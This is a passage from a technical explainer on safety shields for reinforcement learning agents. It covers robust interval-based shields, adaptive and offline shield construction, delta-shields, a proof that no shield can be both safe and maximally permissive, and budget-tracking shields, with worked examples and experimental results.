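| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.081% |

With 100 samples or more, a union bound over a quarter of a million transitions is only about four times as high as the bound for a single transition, because the formula depends on the number of transitions only through its logarithm.

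### From intervals to a shield

In the classical safety game, the opponent picks the next outcome. In a robust MDP, it picks the probabilities of the outcomes, within the intervals. The shield's computation finds β(s), the lowest probability of breaking the rule that the agent can ensure from state s against such an opponent. As in the safety game, each state also records the state of the rule automaton. The values satisfy

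- β(s) = 1 if the rule is already broken in s
- β(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) otherwise,

where P(s, a) is the set of all probability distributions that fit the intervals. Value iteration starts with β = 0 in every state where the rule is intact and applies the second line again and again until the values settle. The safety proof doesn't need the exact solution. Any table of values that the formula would not raise is an upper bound on the risk, and that is enough.

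A small example shows how the opponent uses the intervals. A robot has tried one move 100 times. It reached the intended cell 90 times and slipped into a neighbouring cell 10 times, and it never hit the bomb that lies next to both. For simplicity, each interval has a confidence of 95% on its own, and the later risks are made up:

| Outcome | Count | Interval | Later risk β | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
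| Intended cell | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 1% | 82.4% |
| Neighbouring cell | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 20% | 14.0% |
| Bomb | 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 100% | 3.6% |

The opponent first gives every outcome its lower bound, which uses up 87.3% of the probability. It then assigns as much of the remaining probability as it can to the most dangerous outcome, the bomb, and the rest to the next most dangerous. The worst-case risk is 0.824 × 1% + 0.14 × 20% + 0.036 × 100%, or about 7.2%. Under the point estimates, the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. With a risk limit of 5%, a shield based on point estimates would allow the move, but a robust shield would block it.

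If β in the initial state exceeds the permitted violation probability p, the construction yields no shield. Otherwise, the shield allows only choices that keep the worst-case risk of the whole run within p, which it tracks as a "violation budget". Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent then always has an allowed choice, and that every policy the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most p in the true environment, as long as the true probabilities lie in the intervals.

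The guarantee thus involves two probabilities. The first is p, the risk that the designers accept in each run. The second is the chance, at most 5% in the experiments, that the data were misleading and the guarantee does not hold at all. More runs don't reduce the second risk, because every run uses a shield built from the same data.

### What a count of zero cannot show

The formula for u never gives zero, however large N is. Even a million samples without an accident are compatible with an accident probability of one in ten million. Classical shields depend on certain transitions being impossible, which no amount of sampling can prove without further assumptions.

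One such assumption is that the transition graph is known. On the 225-cell grid, each move can end in at most five cells, which leaves 5,625 transitions to cover instead of 253,125. The upper bound after 100 samples falls only from 14.9% to 11.6%. More importantly, the graph prevents the opponent from using impossible transitions. Without it, the opponent could move the robot from one corner of the grid straight onto a bomb in the opposite corner, since no finite sample rules this out.

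The other common assumption is that every transition that exists has at least a minimum probability, p_min. If the lower bounds of all observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, they rule out an unobserved outcome at the chosen confidence. In the example with the bomb, the lower bounds add up to only 87.3%, so they rule out an unobserved outcome only if p_min is above 12.7%. If the same outcome occurs every time and p_min is 1%, 368 samples are enough for one transition at τ = 0.05. Requiring 95% confidence in the whole grid raises this number to about 1,600.

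Both assumptions require some of the prior knowledge that the data were supposed to replace. Setting p_min to 1% assumes that no possible event in the environment is rarer than that. Coins and dice meet this condition, but a mechanical failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours does not, and safety rules are often meant to guard against such rare failures.

### How much data a robust shield needs

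Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of three small environments:

- In Media Streaming, the agent fills a data buffer at a slow or a fast rate and must not use the fast rate more than 50 times in 100 steps. A variant replaces this rule with a randomly changing danger level.
- In Color Bomb Gridworld, a robot crosses a 15-by-15 grid where 10% of moves slip. It must avoid bombs or, in the variant, reach a medic within 10 steps of touching one.
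- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while a ghost moves towards it 40% of the time and otherwise at random. In the slippery variant, 10% of the agent's own moves go wrong.

The permitted risk was 5% in Pacman, 50% in the slippery version, and 1% for the rule about medics. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and set the confidence in the whole model to 95%.

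They compared four shields. Two used the method of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are known. One of these had the true probabilities, and the other had point estimates. The remaining two shields were robust, one with a known graph and the other with a known minimum probability.

The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards but frequently broke the permitted limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields stayed within the limit whenever they existed, but with few samples they sometimes did not exist. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were so wide with the fewest samples that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case. With slightly more samples, the robust shields were safer than required and earned lower rewards. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of the shield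 that used the true probabilities.

The measurements alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers checked each setting on only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to tell a 4% violation rate from a 6% one. The measurements do show that point estimates fail by a visible margin, but the case for the robust shields depends on the proof.

The samples came from a simulator, which the researchers could query about any action in any state, including the worst action next to a bomb. At 20,000 samples for each action in each cell, the 225-cell grid requires 22.5 million samples. A real robot could not collect data this way without hitting bombs. The method therefore solves the statistical half of the problem, but not how to obtain the data safely. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee covers the simulated world.

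A good abstraction reduces the number of samples needed. Pacman's 28 free cells allow up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but coins don't affect safety, so the shield needs only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which give 4,624 states. Better statistical methods also help. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) compares several ways to turn the same 100,000 simulated trajectories into bounds. On the smallest version of an aircraft benchmark, the widest bounds (0.618 to 0.828) were nearly six times as wide as the tightest (0.725 to 0.761).

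### Using someone else's records

Many systems already run under an older controller, such as a hand-written program, and keep logs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from such a log, so the agent doesn't have to act before it has one. They assume that the transition graph and the unsafe states are known.

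Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the same margin on both sides of every estimate:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ),

where δ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, compared with the 3.6% that the Clopper-Pearson formula gives for an outcome that never occurred. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals are possible.

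The shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent still has a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield applies this limit separately in each state and ignores the risks already taken, so the total risk of a run can exceed θ. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. If a state has none, the shield allows the action with the lowest estimated risk and any others whose estimated risk is close to it, and the proof no longer applies.

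Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with algorithms that improve on the old controller. A typical one, SPIBB, changes the old controller's behaviour only in situations that the log covers well and copies it elsewhere. This works if the old controller was safe. The shielded version first removes the risky actions from the old controller and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

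The experiments used four benchmarks, each run 1,000 times for every dataset size. With small datasets, the shielded algorithms did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest benchmark, a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, even the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In a benchmark of randomly generated MDPs, where many actions carry some risk of a trap, the shielded policies were also slightly unsafe when datasets were small.

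Using an existing log avoids new accidents during data collection, but only because the old controller already took risky actions. In these experiments, that controller chose at random at least half the time. A careful controller would leave a much less informative log. If it never tried an action, the interval for that action stays as wide as possible, and the shield blocks the action whenever one of its possible outcomes is dangerous.

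### Learning the model during training

If there is neither a simulator nor a log, the agent has to collect the data itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, covers this case for a known transition graph. The method repeats a simple loop:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all transitions seen so far.
2. Compute a shield that allows an action if the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any within one percentage point of it.
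3. Train the agent under this shield for 1,000 episodes, record every transition, and start again.

The researchers compared several ways to estimate the model. Only Hoeffding intervals had a statistical guarantee, but they sometimes remained too wide to be useful. The default was a method from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which starts with a wide interval and shifts its bounds with each new observation, as if the starting interval counted as a fixed number of earlier samples. If it counts as 10 samples and runs from almost 0 to 1, then its width after N real samples is 10/(N + 10), or about 9 percentage points at N = 100 and 0.1 at N = 10,000. The intervals soon become narrow enough for a permissive shield, but they eventually become too narrow. For an event with a probability of 50%, the typical sampling error after 10,000 samples is 0.5 percentage points,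 about five times the width of the interval, so the interval will usually miss the true value.

When an action's risk is known only to lie within an interval, a shield can use either the upper or the lower bound. Suppose the risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

The researchers ran 21 configurations 100 times each across five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. They compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent penalized for violations, and with an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities.

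The contrast was sharpest in an environment called "gravity", where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 points and crashed in 99.2% of episodes, despite the penalty. With a shield that used the true model, it earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%. With the default adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and crashed in 3.9%. The adaptive shield was therefore about as safe as the one that used the true model, but the agent earned less than half the reward.

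#### Why caution can preserve its own mistakes

The researchers found that an adaptive shield can get stuck and never converge on the best possible shield, no matter how many episodes the agent runs. At first, most intervals are wide, so most actions look dangerous in the worst case. A robust shield does not distinguish actions with hardly any data from actions known to be dangerous, so it blocks both. The agent then never tries the blocked actions, and their intervals never narrow.

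The remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When the random choices were restricted to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had approved one route, and so missed better routes in two environments. But ignoring the shield in 5% of steps means taking about five unprotected actions in a 100-step episode. The method can therefore reduce accidents during training but cannot rule them out, and it gives no bound on their number.

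Getting stuck can also make the agent less safe, as happened in the aircraft environment, where the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. Under the default robust shield, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the shield's 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and flown it often. The intervals for that route were therefore narrow, so in the worst case it looked safer than rarely flown alternatives that may have been better, and the shield kept the agent on it. For most of training, no action met the limit, and the shield relied on its fallback rule.

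Updating the shield more often made this worse. With a new shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% when the shield was replaced every 2,000 episodes. This fits the explanation, since an early shield is built from less data and commits the agent sooner. In the gravity environment, however, more frequent updates made the final policy safer but less rewarding, so no single interval was best.

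#### How far ahead to look

Unlike a classical shield, the adaptive shield considers only a fixed number of steps ahead. The "crossroads" environment tests this limitation. The agent chooses between two roads and must then follow the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but puts the agent at risk of slipping into an unsafe state.

| Steps considered | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
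|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With up to 75 steps, the shield made no difference at the crossroads. The final policy took the dangerous road and did exactly as badly as the unshielded agent. With 100 steps, the computation covered the whole dangerous road, and the agent always took the safe road. A designer who doesn't know how long a danger can take to materialise would have no reason to prefer 100 steps to 75. Choosing a very large number can also remove almost all the reward, as in the gravity results, because the worst-case risk accumulates with every step considered.

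### Treating the unknown as safe

All of these methods assume some knowledge of the environment's structure, whether a graph or a minimum probability. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, tried to do without either. Their shield learns an automaton from the agent's experience. The algorithm arranges all recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree and merges branches that appear to behave alike. Merging lets the shield generalise. If an action led to a crash in one situation, the shield also blocks it in situations merged with that one.

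The standard algorithm merges two branches unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training, there are too few data to produce many contradictions, so the algorithm would merge situations that have little in common. Waga and colleagues therefore required two branches to share a sufficiently long sequence before merging them.

Waga and colleagues also had to decide how the shield should treat actions that the agent had never tried. The classical construction would block them because the learned automaton contains no safe continuation for them. The agent could then never learn anything new, so the researchers made the shield treat every untried action as safe. This is the opposite of the robust approach and has the opposite weakness, because the agent has to experience at least one accident of each kind before the shield can prevent others like it. They prove safety only in the limit,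 once the agent has explored every action the shield allows and the automaton is correct. The proof also assumes that the shield can observe every source of randomness, such as the tank's inflow and outflow.

On all seven benchmarks, with 30 training runs each, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, including by about 77% in a car-racing simulation. The smallest reported reduction was in a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, where the average fell from 6,996 to 5,623. The final policy in that grid was less safe than the one trained without a shield, avoiding accidents in 73% of test episodes instead of 80%, probably because some merges were wrong and blocked useful exploration. Learning the automaton added up to two and a half hours to training.

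Georgescu and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that shields that learn their model typically regain strong guarantees only after the model has converged, and that until then they do not explicitly ensure that the agent always has an allowed action.

### When the dynamics change after deployment

Statistical guarantees depend on the future resembling the data. If the environment changes, a large set of old data makes estimates slow to adjust. Suppose a robot has taken 10,000 steps on a dry floor without slipping, and then the floor ices over and it slips on 10% of its steps. After 100 steps on ice with 10 slips, the pooled estimate of the slip rate is 10/10,100, or about 0.1%. The confidence interval around this estimate is narrow and excludes the current rate of 10%.

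The updating intervals from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* partly address this. If new observations fall outside the current interval, the method gives the earlier interval less weight. The model then adapts faster, but only after those observations arrive.

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens while a shield relearns dynamics that have changed. A robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes. For the first 350 episodes, every action moves it one cell. Then the floor becomes slippery, and every action moves it two cells. The shield uses a small neural network to predict the robot's next cell and blocks any move that it predicts will end in a hole. When a prediction turns out wrong, the shield collects 1,000 samples and retrains the network.

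The shield prevented every fall in the first phase but failed immediately after the change, because it still checked the cell next to the robot while the robot now landed one cell further on. The proposed solution keeps the robot at a distance from danger that grows with the prediction error. If the robot lands one cell away from the predicted position, the shield blocks every move predicted to end within one cell of a hole. The extra margin disappears after 800 steps of correct predictions.

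Over 50 trials, the average rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield and 0.0018% with the growing margin. The version with the margin had no falls in 60% of trials. In two trials, however, the agent never recovered after the floor returned to normal. The outdated network kept sending the robot into a hole, and because every episode ended there, the robot never collected the data needed to correct the network.

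The margin also depends on a wrong prediction having already occurred. The first one is usually harmless on this grid because most cells are not holes, but a car on black ice may crash the first time a prediction is wrong.

The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates hidden properties of the environment at run time and blocks actions according to how uncertain its predictions are. It consistently reduced safety violations in simulated environments outside the range it was trained on. But it needs an existing dataset to learn how the dynamics can vary, and its theory limits the average rate of violations without ruling them out.

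A stricter solution, used in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, is to prove safety in advance for every value that an unknown quantity might take. The shield starts with very loose bounds on the unknowns, so it is very conservative at first, and it allows more actions as observations tighten the bounds.

The tank shows how an agent can safely learn about dynamics that are not known in advance. Suppose the engineers know only that the open valve has a constant inflow between 1 and 10 litres per second. At the highest possible inflow, the rule from the previous section, 99 − 3r, lets the agent open the valve at 69 litres or below, so the agent can safely try it at 60. If the level rises by 2 litres in the first second and the outflow is at most 1 litre per second, the inflow is at most 3 litres per second, and the limit rises to 90 litres. This works only because the agent could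 safely open the valve at some levels even if the inflow was 10 litres per second.

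## What happens when no behaviour is perfectly safe?

The tank's agent could safely learn about the inflow because some water levels carried no risk. Many environments have no such states. A car's brakes may fail once in 100,000 uses, and a gust of wind may catch a drone on any street. The safety game does not account for how unlikely a failure is, so a car that will eventually need its brakes has no winning region and therefore no classical shield.

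Where a classical shield does exist, it may leave the agent hardly any choice. Heck and colleagues tested one in a 5-by-3 grid corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained only for reward had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for sensors and actuators. A model that leaves out their rare failures is too optimistic, but one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield avoids both extremes by accounting for how likely the failures are.

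### A horizon and a threshold

The usual probabilistic shield has two settings. The horizon h is the number of steps it looks ahead, and the threshold ε is the risk it accepts within those steps. To compute the shield, an algorithm finds x(s, h), the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that the agent can achieve from state s:

- x(s, h) = 1 if s is unsafe
- x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not unsafe
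- x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′, h − 1) otherwise.

The shield allows an action if the sum in the last line, worked out for that action, is at most ε.

Without a horizon, the threshold would often be useless. Suppose every step carries an unavoidable failure risk of 0.1%. The total risk is about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. It approaches 100% as the number of steps grows, so with an infinite horizon, every action's risk would exceed any threshold below 100%. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. However, the shield does not account for danger beyond the horizon, as the crossroads example in the previous section showed.

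*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold with a delivery drone that flies between buildings on a grid. Each cell has a wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The researchers computed three shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and also trained an agent without a shield.

The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, a narrow path with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a risk threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a threshold of 0, it took the longest route, all the way around the buildings, and earned a lower final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents allowed a small risk also learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed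 no risk.

With a threshold of 0.05, more than 5% of deliveries can fail. The shield repeats its test at every step, and each time it calculates the risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. An action with an immediate crash risk of 5% therefore passes the test if the agent could avoid all later risk. An agent that takes 20 such actions in a row crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

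*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness but still favours such shields. The alternative, tracking past risks, is harder to compute and tends to be conservative. It also means blocking an action because of a risk the agent has already survived.

### The delta-shield

With a fixed threshold, the agent can also reach a state where every action is too risky. The shield then has nothing to offer and needs a fallback, such as braking. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided this problem with a relative test. Their δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Let val(s, a) be the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s, and let opt(s) be the smallest of these values over all actions. The shield allows a if

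δ · val(s, a) ≤ opt(s).

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. With δ = 1/2, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. For example, if the safest action has a 10% risk, an action with a 20% risk still passes (numbers from *Towards Responsible AI*). The safest action always passes, so the shield is always realizable, meaning it always allows at least one action.

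Jansen and colleagues tested the shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, with a horizon of 10 steps and 300 training episodes. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with two ghosts, it won 40% with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the rates were 7% and 1%. With four ghosts, the agent never won, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that a shield that looks only ten steps ahead cannot keep several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

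When a state offers an action with no risk, opt(s) is zero, so for any δ above zero, only actions with zero risk pass the relative test. In such a state, the δ-shield acts as a classical shield. For example, if the drone can avoid all risk by taking a ten-kilometre detour, the shield forbids a direct route with a crash risk of one in a million.

#### How small risks add up

The δ-shield also gives no guarantee about the total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with an example of three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a careful action, which always leads to the next state, and a risky one, which causes a disaster 10% of the time. In the third state, the agent has no choice, and a disaster follows 10% of the time.

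An agent that is always careful has a total risk of 10%. If it takes one risky action, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. With δ = 1/2, the shield compares half of 19% with 10% and allows the risky action in the first state. If the agent survives, the numbers in the second state are exactly the same, so the shield allows the risky action there too. The total risk is then

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

If the designers had set a limit of 20%, one risky action would have been acceptable but not two. The shield can't enforce this because it doesn't record the first risk. The error also grows with the number of choices. With ten such choices before the last state, the δ-shield would allow a risky action every time, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%.

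The example also helps to show whether a risk that the agent has survived should still count. If 1,000 drones all take both risky actions, the first action destroys 100, the second destroys 90 of the remaining 900, and the last state destroys 81 of the remaining 810. A 20% limit on the whole mission applies to all 1,000 drones, so the 100 lost to the first action still count, even though that risk is over for a drone that has reached the second state. The total loss is 271 drones, which exceeds the limit.

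Jansen and colleagues knew that a sequence of bad choices could violate the safety requirement with high probability. They considered a stricter shield that assumes the worst about all later choices, but noted it might block every action or restrict the agent too much. Newer shields make the same compromise. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable.

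### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A shield with a memory could have blocked the second risky action. But Heck and colleagues proved that even unlimited memory cannot restore everything that the classical shield offers. They carried its two guarantees over to a risk limit between 0 and 1:

- Safety: whatever the agent's policy, the total risk under the shield stays within the limit.
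- Maximal permissiveness: the shield never changes a policy that already stays within the limit.

Their counterexample has five states and a risk limit of 50%. In the first state, a fair coin decides whether the agent moves to a state called "heads" or one called "tails". In both of these, the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one. The last two states are the good and the bad ending. The agent has four possible policies, apart from random mixtures:

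| After heads | After tails | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0% | yes |
| fatal | safe | 50% | yes |
| safe | fatal | 50% | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 100% | no |

Suppose some shield had both guarantees. The proof derives a contradiction:

1. The policy that is fatal only after heads stays within the limit. A maximally permissive shield must not change it, so it must allow the fatal action after heads.
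2. For the same reason, the shield must allow the fatal action after tails.
3. Now take an agent that chooses the fatal action in both states. If the coin shows heads, the shield observes exactly what it would have observed in step 1, so it has to allow the action again. If the coin shows tails, the same holds for step 2.
4. The shield therefore never interferes with this agent, whose risk is 100%. So the shield is not safe.

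The argument extends to any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 10%, for example, suppose the agent reaches the coin toss with probability 10%, fails immediately with probability 5%, and otherwise ends up safe. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk after reaching the coin toss is at most 50%.

The problem disappears when the risk limit is zero. A policy with no total risk has no risk after either heads or tails, so the shield can assess each situation separately. This is why the classical shield can offer both guarantees.

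The shield lacks information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A better model or a faster computer would not help, because the example is tiny and the shield already has all the probabilities. A program that could inspect the complete policy in advance could add up the risks of both branches. But a shield is supposed to work with any agent, including a neural network that changes throughout training.

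### Guessing what happens on the other branches

A shield that observes only one branch has to assume something about the rest. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all branches it has not observed. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far:

Σ Pr(k) · (q_k − v_k),

where Pr(k) is the probability of the branch up to step k, v_k is the lowest achievable risk before the agent's choice, and q_k is the lowest achievable risk after it. The shield intervenes when this sum would exceed the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

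In the row of three states with a limit of 20%, the agent may take 10 percentage points of extra risk. The first risky action uses 19 − 10 = 9 points. The second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks it. But the optimistic shield fails in the coin example. The fatal action after heads uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, exactly the permitted amount. The calculation is the same after tails, so the shield allows both fatal actions.

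The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent acts as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It tracks how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy. In the row of three states, that policy has a risk of 27.1%, and the agent has to reduce this by 7.1 percentage points before it may take a risk. A careful first action reduces it by 27.1 − 19 = 8.1 points, so the shield then allows the risky action in the second state. In the coin example, the shield blocks both fatal actions, which makes the total risk zero even though the designers were willing to accept 50%.

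Each shield keeps one of the two guarantees and weakens the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy within the limit, but it intervenes only once the observed choices rule out every such policy. The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it may block an action as long as some dangerous policy fits the observed choices. Both require little computation because they need only a running total.

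### Saturated shields

A shield can also block just one of the two fatal actions. For example, it can allow the one after heads and block the one after tails, which uses the full 50%. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed even one more policy.

Many saturated shields can exist for the same environment. With the coin, a shield could instead allow the fatal action only after tails. It could also allow the action with a probability of up to 30% after heads and up to 70% after tails. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block. The best shield cannot be determined mathematically, because it depends on where a risk is most useful to the agent.

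Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof does not provide a general way to compute one. Instead, they approach one step by step, using a log of what the agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
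4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

Every shield along the way is safe, and the shields become more permissive as the log grows. But the order of the log affects which risks the shield accepts. If the fatal action after heads comes first, the shield accepts it and must later reject the one after tails. Useless risks early in the log can therefore use up the permitted risk and force the shield to reject more useful ones later.

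The method also works without an existing log. The agent starts with the strictest shield, and after each episode the algorithm adds the choices the agent tried to make. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield immediately would let the agent take a permissible risk at the first attempt, but it would make the shield unsafe. If the coin showed heads, the updated shield would allow the fatal action because it had not yet allowed anything after tails. The same would happen with heads and tails swapped. The total risk would again be 100%, although the shield in use at each moment would be safe on its own.

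### How the shields compare in practice

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. The first two were the slippery corridor and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. In the other two, a drone delivers packages on a 13-by-8 or a 21-by-15 grid with obstacles and a zone where it can crash into other drones. On each model, they tested the shields with three agents: a greedy one trained only for reward, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They used three risk limits for each model, which gave 36 combinations.

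For each combination, the researchers worked out the total risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over 50-step episodes. They calculated the risk exactly from the model where they could. For the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields, they estimated it from three simulations of a million steps each. The offline shields used a log of one million steps.

All four models have some policy with zero risk, so the original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one. The researchers therefore added a version that compares the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The results for the greedy drone show the total risk first and then the share of allowed choices:

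| Shield | Small grid, limit 5% | Small grid, limit 20% | Large grid, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| δ-shield with differences | 0.1%, 21.1% | 24.0%, all | 13.9%, 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 23.4%, 81.3% | 24.2%, all | 58.6%, 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| Built online | 4.9%, 25.4% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 19.7%, 73.3% |
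| Built from a log | 5.0%, 25.9% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 20.0%, 74.3% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0%, 20.8% | 5.4%, 23.9% | 0%, 16.0% |

With the shields built from a log, the agent's risk was almost exactly what the designers permitted. On the small grid with a limit of 20%, this let the agent make about three times as many of its own choices as it could under the classical shield. The online version was somewhat stricter on that grid but needed no data in advance. The pessimistic shield was no better than the classical one, and the optimistic shield exceeded the limit in all three columns.

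The δ-shield is harder to judge. On the small grid, it blocked nearly every risk with a 5% limit but nothing with a 20% limit. On the large grid, it was both safe and more permissive than any shield with a guarantee. A δ-shield can therefore suit a particular agent very well, but designers can't tell beforehand from its test whether it will.

The last row shows the value of memory. A shield without memory decides by the current state alone, so it treats all routes into that state alike. But lacking memory can also help, because a decision about one visit to a state then applies to every visit. When the drone on the small grid acted at random and the limit was 20%, the shield without memory allowed 81.2% of the drone's choices. The shield with memory allowed 72.2%, no more than the classical shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats the same history.

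In most cases, 40,000 logged steps brought permissiveness close to the highest level the researchers measured. The online shield made at least 700 decisions per second in 50-step episodes, which is fast enough for many uses. It slows down as episodes get longer because each history contains more choices to check. On the small grid, it made about 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes.

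These tests used exact probabilities and fully trained agents, and they measured allowed choices instead of reward. Shielding an agent that starts from scratch is harder, because the first risks in the log would come from an untrained agent and the method never withdraws a permission to make room for a better one.

### Giving the agent a budget

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that observe only what the agent does. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids it by also making the agent declare how much risk it intends to take on each branch.

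Each state in this method carries a number q, the remaining violation budget. It is the highest probability of disaster that the agent may still incur from that point on. At the start, q equals the overall limit p. Whenever the agent takes an action, it also assigns a budget α(s′) to every state that could come next. The shield accepts the assignment under two conditions:

- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′
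- Σ P(s, a, s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from s′, so the first condition ensures that the agent can always stay within its new budget. The second condition prevents the average budget from growing. If the agent picks its action at random, the sum also averages over those actions.

A disaster state has β = 1, so the agent must assign it a budget of 1. The average budget starts at p and never rises. Since every run that ends in disaster counts as 1 in that average, the probability of disaster can never exceed p.

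With the coin, the agent starts with a budget of 50%. To take the fatal action after heads, it has to assign 100% to heads and 0% to tails. It can also do the reverse, or assign 50% to each and take the fatal action half the time. It can't assign 100% to both. The shield still observes only one branch, but it now also has the budget the agent assigned to the other.

In the row of three states, the agent starts with a budget of 20%. The first risky action leads to disaster with a probability of 10%, which leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 11.1% for the second state. Another risky action would need 19%, so the agent can only take it randomly, with a probability of at most 12%, which uses up the rest of the budget. If the agent was careful in the first state, it keeps the full 20% and can take the risky action in the second state with certainty.

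The paper proves that every policy under this shield stays within the limit, including those the agent tries during training. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield also earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit. Otherwise, the reward approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

The method requires someone to know the safety-relevant probabilities, although the intervals from the previous section can replace exact values. The agent's state now includes a budget, and its actions include an assignment for every possible next state, so the task is larger and can take longer to learn.

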